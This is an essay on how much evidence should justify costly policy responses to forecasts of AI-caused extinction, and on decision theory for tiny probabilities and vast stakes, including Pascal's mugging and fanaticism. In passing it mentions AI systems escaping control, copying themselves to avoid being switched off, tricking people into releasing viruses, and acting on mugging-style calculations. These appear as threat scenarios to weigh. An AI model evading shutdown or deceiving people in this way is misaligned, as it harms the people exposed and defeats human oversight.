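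He supports this by inventing competing predictions, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, or that a dictator called Carol will torture all living things. Both would be terrible, and he gives the first a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most of them must be very improbable. If 10,000 such claims are mutually incompatible, their average probability can't exceed 1 in 10,000. A detailed claim should therefore get a tiny probability by default, and anyone who wants to give it a larger one has to argue for it.

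Relying on several unlikely claims also sharply reduces an action's expected value. If an action depends on three independent claims, and each has a 1% chance of being true, its expected value is a millionth of what it would be if all three were certain. Thorstad thinks relying on a small probability might work once, depending on the numbers, but not a dozen times.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the probability negligible. He complained that Thorstad had earlier called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it, when an inconclusive case can still justify a probability of 1%, or 30%. He also found the carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another reader suggested that the two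 really disagreed about whether the probability of the time of perils was below about 1 in 10,000.

Yetter-Chappell is right that "unproven" doesn't mean "improbable enough to ignore", but somebody still has to supply the probability, as Thorstad rightly says. Thorstad's argument about incompatible claims works better against the time of perils than against extinction by AI. "AI kills everyone by 2100" is a broad outcome that could happen in many ways, so counting rival stories doesn't show that its probability is tiny. Thorstad's demand for extended argument does apply to it, and Carlsmith tries to meet that demand with his six premises. A critic who finds the attempt inadequate should say which premise fails.

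### Narayanan and Kapoor on costly policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set their standard of evidence for governments in particular. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on the number, and everyone would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because most published probabilities come from a reliable method and listeners assume that AI forecasts do too.

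They know of only three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past cases, which AI extinction lacks. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted theory. Sherlock Holmes can put exact odds on catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would escape control. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, but a sceptic would want proof of skill on similar questions, and the tournament showed that nobody has such a record for extinction.

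Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes the public an explanation when it limits people's freedom, and that it should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would hurt the people and companies who expect to benefit from such models. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work, or to private companies that use them. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so he doesn't seem to oppose forecasting in general.

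Thorstad thinks that acting on these forecasts has already done harm. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that lobbying about extinction had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation. He said that a California bill had failed and that urgent problems such as deepfake pornography had not been regulated as they needed to be. California is a poor example, since its governor signed laws against deepfakes anyway. Thorstad's general point is still right, because precautions take up time that legislators and researchers could have used for other things.

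### Replies to the demanding position

Doing nothing also relies on a probability. A government that refuses to spend 1 to prevent a loss of 1,000 is behaving as if the risk were below 0.1%. If nobody can justify a figure of 3%, nobody can use the same methods to justify one below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments have to justify restricting people but not leaving them alone. That principle is reasonable when the people left alone endanger only themselves, but it is much weaker here, because a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people who never agreed to the risk. Medicine regulators already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer for that reason. Many precautions also restrict nobody, such as funding research into detecting dangerous behaviour.

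Uncertainty doesn't favour safety either. Yetter-Chappell argues that even a model that deserves 99% confidence can't establish that the stakes are low if a credible alternative implies that they are extremely high. The same applies to the probability of a disaster. Suppose that a listener is 90% confident in a view that puts the risk at 0.01%, and gives the other 10% to a view that puts it at 5%. Her overall estimate is

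0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.51%

That is five times the 0.1% threshold, even though she is 90% confident that the risk is only a tenth of the threshold. As with argument failure, doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the overall estimate. Thorstad would ask where the 5% came from and why she gives it a 10% chance, and she would need to justify both numbers.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the burden of proof on people who offer reassurance, demanding "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about" (quoted in Navaie 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). This is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. Concluding that there is nothing to worry about requires a probability near zero, whereas a person could think the risk is 1% and still accept that the evidence does not justify a ban.

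Uncertainty doesn't always favour precaution, because the precaution may be dangerous too. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn that governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers and then kept them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it gave the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons because of the threat of nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp worry most about proposals such as one by Nick Bostrom, who considered fitting everyone with cameras and microphones so that the police could stop anyone about to destroy civilisation. An authoritarian government could use such a system for other purposes.

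The formula can include this danger. If a measure has a probability *h* of causing a loss as bad as the one it prevents, it is worth taking only when

p > C / L + h

If the cost is still 1 and the loss 1,000, but the measure itself has a 0.5% chance of causing an equal disaster, the probability needed to justify it rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is then too low, though the experts' 3% is still high enough. The risk of causing such a disaster is close to zero for research funding, but not for worldwide surveillance.

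### Rules for the people who produce the estimates

A listener who has to rely on other people's estimates has an interest in how those people make them. Cremer and Kemp think that one outlook, which they call the *techno-utopian approach*, has dominated the study of existential risk. On this approach, the distant future matters mainly for the enormous number of happy, technologically enhanced beings it might contain. Under Bostrom's definition, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion peaceful years without major technological progress would both count as existential catastrophes. Few people would group those two together, so a reader who sees a probability of "existential catastrophe" may think it covers only deaths, when part of it covers a future that the researcher finds disappointing.

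Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and to state their moral and factual assumptions. They also want people from more countries, professions and ways of thinking to enter the field, which depends heavily on a few rich donors and a few universities. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine the field's policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

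Their case for assemblies rests partly on mathematical models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers did better than a group of individually more able ones. They add that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. This is some evidence that citizens make good decisions about how to live, but very little evidence that they can estimate what a superintelligence would do. An assembly's probability might also depend heavily on the wording of the question, as it did for the graduates who answered 5% in one survey and 1 in 15 million in another. Citizens are better placed to decide how much to give up for a precaution and which losses matter most. Researchers whose work outsiders can check would then estimate *p*, which is close to Jeffrey's division of labour.

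Navaie proposes a code for that research with eight principles, including openness, full reporting of failures, independent checks, attempts to break each result and a record of what remains uncertain. The most relevant principle here is that safety claims should have stronger evidence the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failure is. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose a number for AI because nobody has the data to calculate one. The code instead sorts claims into four tiers by how people will use them.

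| Use of the claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploring an idea | Label guesses as guesses, list the uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest |
| Guiding further research | Register the plan in advance, report failures and give others what they need to repeat the work |
| Showing that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Add independent repetition or a serious attempt at refutation, and a report on efforts to make the method fail |
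| Justifying the release of a system or a government decision | Follow all eight principles, unless publication would itself be dangerous |

The last tier applies to both sides of the dispute. A company that says its system is safe to release would have to meet it, and so would a researcher whose study a government uses to justify a pause. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor Eric Schmidt's remark about turning the computers off comes close to meeting it, though both were speaking to journalists or the public, not publishing research.

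Current research doesn't meet it either, as far as Navaie can tell. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person who judged them. Nobody has shown that papers that follow the code are right more often, and Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs testing. Navaie also defines the eighth principle as avoiding bias in one table and as stating what a result means for decisions in another. If only one company adopted the code, it would spend time and money that its rivals saved, so Navaie suggests that journals, funders and regulators require everyone to follow it.

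### A graded standard

The threshold and the code both suggest that no single standard of evidence suits every response to a forecast. It is more workable to require more evidence as an action becomes costlier and harder to undo. The thresholds in this table assume a loss of 1,000 and a measure that is fully effective and causes no disaster of its own. The costs are illustrative.

| Action | Cost | Threshold | Can people undo it? | Evidence to require |
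|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, safety tests, emergency planning | 0.1 | 0.01% | Easily | A described mechanism that critics have not refuted |
| Incident reports and outside testing of AI systems | 1 | 0.1% | By repealing the rule | Estimates above the threshold from groups that disagree with each other |
| A temporary halt to the most advanced development | 20 | 2% | Mostly, if it has an end date | A published argument that has survived hostile review, and evidence that the halt would reduce the risk |
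| A permanent worldwide ban with intrusive surveillance | 200 | 20% | With great difficulty | Repeated direct evidence of the danger, evidence that the ban would not create another, and public consent |

On these numbers, 0.38% is enough for the first two actions and 3% is enough for the first three. Hubinger's minimum of 10% is not enough for the last. If a temporary halt removed only half the risk, its threshold would rise to 4% and the experts' 3% would no longer be enough.

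The last column is stricter for actions with greater downsides because the estimated probability may be wrong. A government that requires outside testing can repeal the rule with little loss if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it can't easily dismantle a surveillance system that has made its officials powerful.

Companies take irreversible actions too. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, whereas a government can lift a restriction on such releases next year. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's example, although delay also does irreversible harm, such as when patients die before a new treatment arrives.

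Many people would reject some part of this standard. Strict believers in expected value would say that an honest probability already reflects the quality of the evidence, so including the last column counts the same doubt twice. That is correct for someone deciding alone, but a government has to convince people who don't share its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept the first row and object to any use of extinction estimates in the third. Cremer and Kemp would want citizens to decide how much weight to give the possible losses before anyone calculated a threshold. Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will save the world, would consider any delay far more harmful.

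Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would object from the other side of the debate that if the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, the repeated direct evidence in the last row can never arrive in time. They could add that building a superintelligence is the least reversible action of all, so the builders should have to meet the strictest standard before they start. If their description of the danger is right, the graded standard supports this second point. While people still dispute that description, the standard's only guidance for a government is to begin with the measures in the first two rows, which even the superforecasters' estimate would justify at these costs.

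## Acting on a very small or disputed probability

If a government counts everyone who might ever live, the probability at which it should act falls almost to zero, and even a one in a trillion chance of saving the future can seem to justify a large sacrifice.

The cause is *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain, or take a one in a trillion chance of securing 10¹⁶ lives, perhaps by making sure that humanity settles other planets. The expected value of the gamble is

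10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives

Suppose one option is certain to save 1,000 people, and another is almost sure to save no one but would save 10,000 in expectation. A person who always maximises expected value will let the 1,000 die and take the gamble. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain outweighs any certain modest gain.

A common argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. An insurer who sells thousands of policies can expect the average claim to be close to its expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this argument depends on which gambles a person faces and how often. Someone who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every second would wait about 32,000 years, on average, for a win.

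### Pascal's mugger

The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Yudkowsky writes the number as 3↑↑↑↑3. With two arrows, it would be 7,625,597,484,987, and with three, it would be a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) containing that many threes.

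This number causes trouble because it takes only a few symbols to write. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. The stranger can make his threat vastly larger while hardly lengthening the description, so the harm grows much faster than the probability shrinks. The objection that he is just as likely to kill the people if he does get the money works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, since any tiny difference between them, multiplied by his number, would still decide the matter. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried about an AI that would do the calculation and act on the result.

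In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes the philosopher Blaise Pascal an offer instead. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet, so the expected gain is 100 days against the loss of one. Pascal hopes the flaw in the argument lies in the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

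### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to justify refusing the mugger's offer is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Bradley Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Someone who sets the threshold at one in a million would ignore both the mugger's offer and the one-in-a-trillion gamble.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in 1714 as an answer to a puzzle he had devised, now called the St Petersburg paradox. In the usual version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, although three players in four win $4 or less. A player who ignores probabilities below one in a million counts only the first 19 tosses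 and values the game at $19.

Monton's rule fails when every outcome is improbable. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number. If the largest prize is $10,000, there are 10,002 possible results, each with a probability of about 0.01%. Only one loses money and the average prize is about $5,000, yet a player who ignores probabilities below 0.1% would ignore every result. The rule also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may be likely, but each exact way those years could go is extremely unlikely.

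A better version, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call *tail discounting*, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends, except to break ties. Under this rule, Pruss's game is worth playing. But saving one life with a probability just above the threshold would be at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that people who ignore risks below a threshold also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. An official with a threshold of one in a million wouldn't care whether a particle collider had a 1 in 2 million or a 1 in 2 billion chance of destroying the Earth, though the first means about 4,000 expected deaths and the second about four.

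*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that a dealer could also take money for nothing from someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a woman owns a ticket with a 10% chance of entering her in a second draw, which gives her a 1 in 500,000 chance of winning $10 billion. Her overall chance is 1 in 5 million, so she ignores it and pays the dealer a cent to swap the ticket for a 10% chance of $1. If the 10% chance comes up, the dealer offers to swap her dollar for the second draw, for another cent. Her chance of winning the $10 billion is now above her threshold, so she accepts. She has paid two cents to end up where she would have been without trading.

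She could avoid this by planning ahead and sticking to her plan. Kosonen considers several such remedies and still concludes that the problem makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible.

Rounding very small probabilities down to zero is easier to defend when nobody knows the probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* contrasts the St Petersburg game, where the chance that the first head comes on the hundredth toss is exactly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, with Pascal's mugging, where Pascal made up the probability. Someone who can't tell whether a probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion or zero has little reason to base a decision on the difference.

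### A ceiling on value

Another response is to deny that larger prizes are always more valuable. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér wrote to Bernoulli that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from an enormous sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, this solves only the version with money, because the prizes could instead be something that doesn't lose its appeal, such as days in heaven. The economist Kenneth Arrow therefore argued that the value a rational person puts on any outcome has an upper limit.

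If nothing can be worth more than 10¹² lives, the one-in-a-trillion gamble is worth at most one life, and saving 1,000 lives is better. Any ceiling below 10¹⁵ gives the same answer. The standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a ceiling, so there is a reason to accept one besides avoiding Pascal's mugging.

But a ceiling on value has strange effects for anyone already close to it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) suppose that the value of 10¹⁰ years of happy life is very close to the maximum, then compare two bets on a fair coin.

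| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | One hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

The extra years in bet B add almost no value, since bet A already comes close to the limit. The extra second of misery can therefore make bet B the worse choice, even though the probabilities are an ordinary 50%.

Distant events also start to matter. If a great many people lived happily in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value may already be near its limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would barely improve it. A donor would have to study the history of other galaxies before deciding whether to help anyone here. A limit is even less attractive when applied to suffering. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate.

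### Distrusting larger promises

Pascal's first reaction to the mugger was sound. He put the chance that the man would return ten times the money at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that he would return 2,000 times the money much lower. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

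The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why it should fall that fast. If one person controls what happens to *N* others, then only about one person in *N* can be in that position. Anyone who seems to be in it should therefore start with a probability of roughly 1/*N*, and

1/*N* × *N* = 1

so the expected effect is about one life, however large *N* is. This defeats Yudkowsky's stranger without a threshold or a ceiling.

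The penalty also applies to true claims. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could penalise a hypothesis even when the hypothesis is probable enough for a rational person to act on. An astronomer, for example, might find an asteroid on course to wipe out humanity and be the only person able to raise the alarm. If she counts the 8.3 billion people alive, her starting probability is about 1 in 8.3 billion, which good telescope images can easily overcome. If she also counts 10⁵⁰ possible descendants, it is 1 in 10⁵⁰, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰ would raise that only to about 1 in 10³⁰. With 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, raising the alarm would still have the higher expected value, but she would be almost certain that no asteroid was coming, despite images that would convince anyone else.

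Yudkowsky had already considered a related penalty, on hypotheses that need a lot of computation. He wondered whether it would require him to believe that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would need less computing power.

### Accepting the long shot

Some philosophers, called fanatics, think people should act on even a very small probability if the possible payoff is large enough. *Summary*, Harris's guide to Hayden Wilkinson's work, describes a donor with £1,500 and two charities to choose from. One will buy mosquito nets and very probably save a life. The other hopes to simulate human brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would give to the second charity if its possible payoff were large enough.

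*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it, though it doesn't claim that fanaticism feels right. People who reject fanaticism must turn down trades that look excellent, and must either rank gambles of the same form inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, for the same reason that a ceiling on value makes distant galaxies relevant. In some cases they must even reject a ranking of two gambles that they know they would accept after learning more.

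These problems are real, but accepting fanaticism also leads to real problems. In one of Kosonen's stories, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss that could create a vast number of happy planets. If the coin lands the wrong way, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for 50 years, after which Satan returns with the same offer. The chance of ever winning in 20 million tosses is far smaller than one in a trillion, but the prize is large enough to make up for the low odds. Pascal accepts every time, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

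Fanaticism also conflicts with simple rules of choice. Suppose two people each hold a ticket for the St Petersburg game, with prizes in units of value instead of dollars. Whatever the second player wins will be finite, and she would gladly exchange it for the first player's unplayed ticket, even though the two tickets were identical before she played. A person who would give up any finite good for a small enough chance of a larger finite one must also, on very weak further assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite reward. That person would be open to the original Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God for the sake of an infinite heaven, however unlikely they think heaven is.

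### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show why the drawbacks can't be avoided. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and continues making offers on the same pattern.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
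|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade multiplies the years by ten for a tiny loss of probability, so each looks excellent. A woman who accepts them all dies that night. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Start with any good outcome that is certain.
2. For a slight fall in its probability, some larger payoff would be adequate compensation.
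3. Repeating the second step brings the probability as close to zero as anyone likes.
4. If each ticket is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.
5. So for any certain good, there is an enormous payoff that is better even at a tiny probability.

The fifth step is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Avoiding it requires rejecting the second step or the fourth. They call rejecting the second step *timidity*, because at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a slight extra risk. Rejecting the fourth means giving up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The woman would then prefer each new ticket to the last but still prefer the first to the final one, so the devil could charge her a fee for each exchange until she was back to her first ticket.

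A ceiling on value and a probability threshold are both forms of timidity. With a threshold of one in a million, the woman accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next, although it is just like the others. The threshold therefore doesn't stop her from trading until her ticket has only about a one in a million chance of working. Hanson's penalty doesn't help either, because it only affects how people estimate probabilities, and the example fixes them.

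Beckstead and Thomas leave the choice open, though they are not inclined to give up transitivity. Their result weakens the popular argument that expected value must be wrong because it has an absurd consequence, since every alternative has one too.

### Adjusting an unreliable estimate

In real life nobody guarantees the probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to do this in 2011.

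Karnofsky's method combines an estimate of how much good an action will do with a *prior*, what someone would expect of such actions before seeing the estimate. Both have a *variance*, which measures how widely the true value might differ from the figure given. Its square root is roughly the size of a typical error. If the prior is centred on zero and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve,

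adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the prior has a variance of 1, so most actions of this kind do between −1 and 1 units of good. Someone now estimates that an action will do 10,000 units, with an error variance of 10⁸. The typical error is then 10,000, as large as the estimate itself. The result is

10,000 × 1 / (1 + 10⁸) ≈ 0.0001

The adjustment depends heavily on how reliable the estimate is.

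| Typical error | Error variance | Estimate of 10,000 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 0.0001 |

If the typical error is always as large as the estimate, exaggerating a claim, such as a mugger's promised payoff, makes it less persuasive. An estimate of 100 shrinks to 0.01, and an estimate of 10,000 shrinks to 0.0001.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the prior is a narrow bell curve. Such a curve falls so quickly that, before anyone makes an estimate, the probability that an action really does 10,000 units of good has more than 21 million zeros after the decimal point. The method rejects the large estimate because the prior had practically ruled out a value that large.

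A slightly different prior gives a very different answer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the action belongs to a rare class whose effects are typically around 10,000 units, and the prior is otherwise unchanged. The same unreliable estimate now shrinks to about 0.45, which is thousands of times more than 0.0001. Both figures are far below 10,000, but 0.45 could be enough to justify an action that takes few resources.

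The right prior depends on the kind of action. No stranger is known to have delivered quadrillions of happy days, so a narrow prior seems fair for the mugger's promise. Public health does have a record of very large effects. The campaign against smallpox eradicated a disease that had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, far more deaths than most health programmes could ever prevent. Work on existential risk has no comparable record, so a donor can't look up the right prior for it. Karnofsky's method is still a good reason to distrust an enormous estimate made by multiplying a few guesses, and to prefer actions with measurable effects.

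### Whether warnings about extinction are muggings

Critics often call the case for reducing existential risk a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says that people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, when a mugging also needs a very small probability. A 1% chance of extinction isn't very small. Among the 8.3 billion people now alive, it amounts to 83 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Someone may think the 1% estimate is wrong, but any sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would be below 1%.

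One person's effect on that risk may be tiny, though. Suppose that $1 billion of research would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and that every dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $1,000 then lowers it by one in a billion. Her gift saves 8.3 lives in expectation, but if she ignored any probability below one in a million, she would keep her money. If a million donors did the same, the research would never happen, even though their gifts together would have lowered the risk by one in a thousand.

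The forum's entry compares such work with voting, which few people would call fanatical even though one vote may have only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election. If electing the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million citizens, the expected benefit of that vote is still $30,000.

If a seatbelt has a 1 in 5 million chance of saving its wearer on any one journey, it has about a 0.8% chance of doing so over 40,000 journeys. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. Unlike a driver, who is protecting herself against a substantial lifetime risk, a donor may give once and never see any effect.

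One test is what would happen if everyone in the same position acted. If all the voters on one side turn out, they may well decide the election, but if a million passers-by all pay the mugger, the chance that any of them receives quadrillions of happy days is still negligible. Research on AI safety is like voting if the whole programme has a reasonable chance of working, and like the mugging if its defenders say that even a one in a trillion chance for the whole programme would be enough because the future is so large.

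In her thesis, Kosonen examines a rule under which people consider what they achieve together, and finds that it has problems, such as deciding who belongs to the group. But she argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that someone who ignores tiny probabilities can still be a longtermist.

Appeals to a vast future can justify trivial acts as well as important ones. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the distant future and a minute chance that an everyday act affects it, rather than on magic. If 10¹⁶ lives depend on the future going well and a pint has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of making the difference, buying it saves ten lives in expectation. But refusing might save as many, and nobody knows which choice would. A donor to AI safety therefore needs some evidence that her gift helps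 more than it harms, and the size of the future isn't evidence of that.

### How long a saved future would last

David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that the risk is high, and asks how much people gain by reducing it. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and extinction is possible in each. If humanity survives this century and the risk in every later century is *r*, it will complete 1/*r* centuries on average, including this one. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds an average of 0.01/*r* centuries.

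| Risk in each later century | Average number of centuries if humanity survives this one | Gain from one percentage point less risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 centuries, or 5 years |
| 1% | 100 | 1 century |
| 0.002% | 50,000 | 500 centuries |

People who are more pessimistic about later centuries should place less value on a given reduction in risk now, because they think something else will probably kill their descendants soon afterwards. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity's expected future is 1/*r* centuries. Removing all of this century's risk then adds *r* × 1/*r* = 1 century to that expectation, whether the risk is 20% or 1%.

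The estimated gain is enormous only if we assume a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but soon falls. The last row shows the result if the risk falls from 20% to 0.002%. Some people who fear AI hope that a superintelligence with human values would make humanity this safe, while others hope that settling other planets would. Both predictions need their own evidence.

The table also shows that even a small credence in the time of perils could dominate the calculation. A person who thinks it 1% likely should count 1% of 500 centuries, or 5 centuries, which is a hundred times the 0.05 she gets from constant risk. At 1 in 10,000 the two are equal, and at 1 in 100,000 the time of perils hardly matters. Thorstad is therefore right to insist on an argument for the 1%, because almost all of the claimed value depends on it.

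His result limits the argument based on future generations, but not the one based on people alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 83 million people alive today in expectation, even if humanity dies out a century later. The model also assumes that an action changes the risk in only one century. A lasting safeguard that cut the risk from 20% to 10% in every century would raise the average number of full centuries humanity survives from four to nine.

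### Using a range of probabilities

Informed people put the risk of extinction by AI anywhere from about 0.1% to 10% or more, and a government may have no good reason to choose one figure. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher. A policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 3% would be justified only if the government used the ordinary average.

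The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility theory. An alternative is to evaluate each measure across the whole range of probabilities. In this example, which uses invented figures, extinction is a loss of 1,000. Outside testing of AI systems causes a loss of 0.2 and removes 30% of the risk, while a temporary halt causes a loss of 20 and removes 60%.

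| Measure | Net gain if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside testing | 0.1 | 2.8 | 29.8 |
| Temporary halt | −19.4 | −14 | 40 |

Testing is worthwhile at every probability in the range, so people who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred can all support it. The halt is worthwhile only if the probability is above 3.3%, and it is better than testing only if the probability is above 6.6%.

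A government that accepts only measures with a net benefit across the whole range of probabilities will therefore choose testing. Testing leaves it 10.2 units worse off than a halt if the risk is really 10%, while a halt leaves it 19.5 units worse off than testing if the risk is really 0.1%. On these numbers, testing has the smaller possible regret, but a less burdensome or more effective halt could reverse that.

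The rule also gives great power to whoever sets the lower end of the range. Testing isn't worthwhile if the probability is below about 0.07%, so a single sceptic who insists on including 0.01% in the range can block it. If the range starts at zero, no precaution that costs anything will pass. Both ends of the range need support, just as a single figure would.

Some measures are useful even if the feared disaster is impossible, so a dispute over its probability need not block them. Equipment that detects new viruses early would help whether a virus emerged naturally or was released by a terrorist or by someone a superintelligence had tricked. If the equipment's value against natural pandemics alone exceeds its cost, a government can decide whether to buy it without estimating the probability of an AI takeover.

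Governments could agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a measure such as a halt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being switched off would raise the sceptics' estimate only to 1%. The halt in the table still loses 14 units at that probability, so this evidence would be too weak a trigger for them. They would have to name a result that would raise their estimate above 3.3%, where the halt breaks even. The concerned group, at 20%, would already want the halt.
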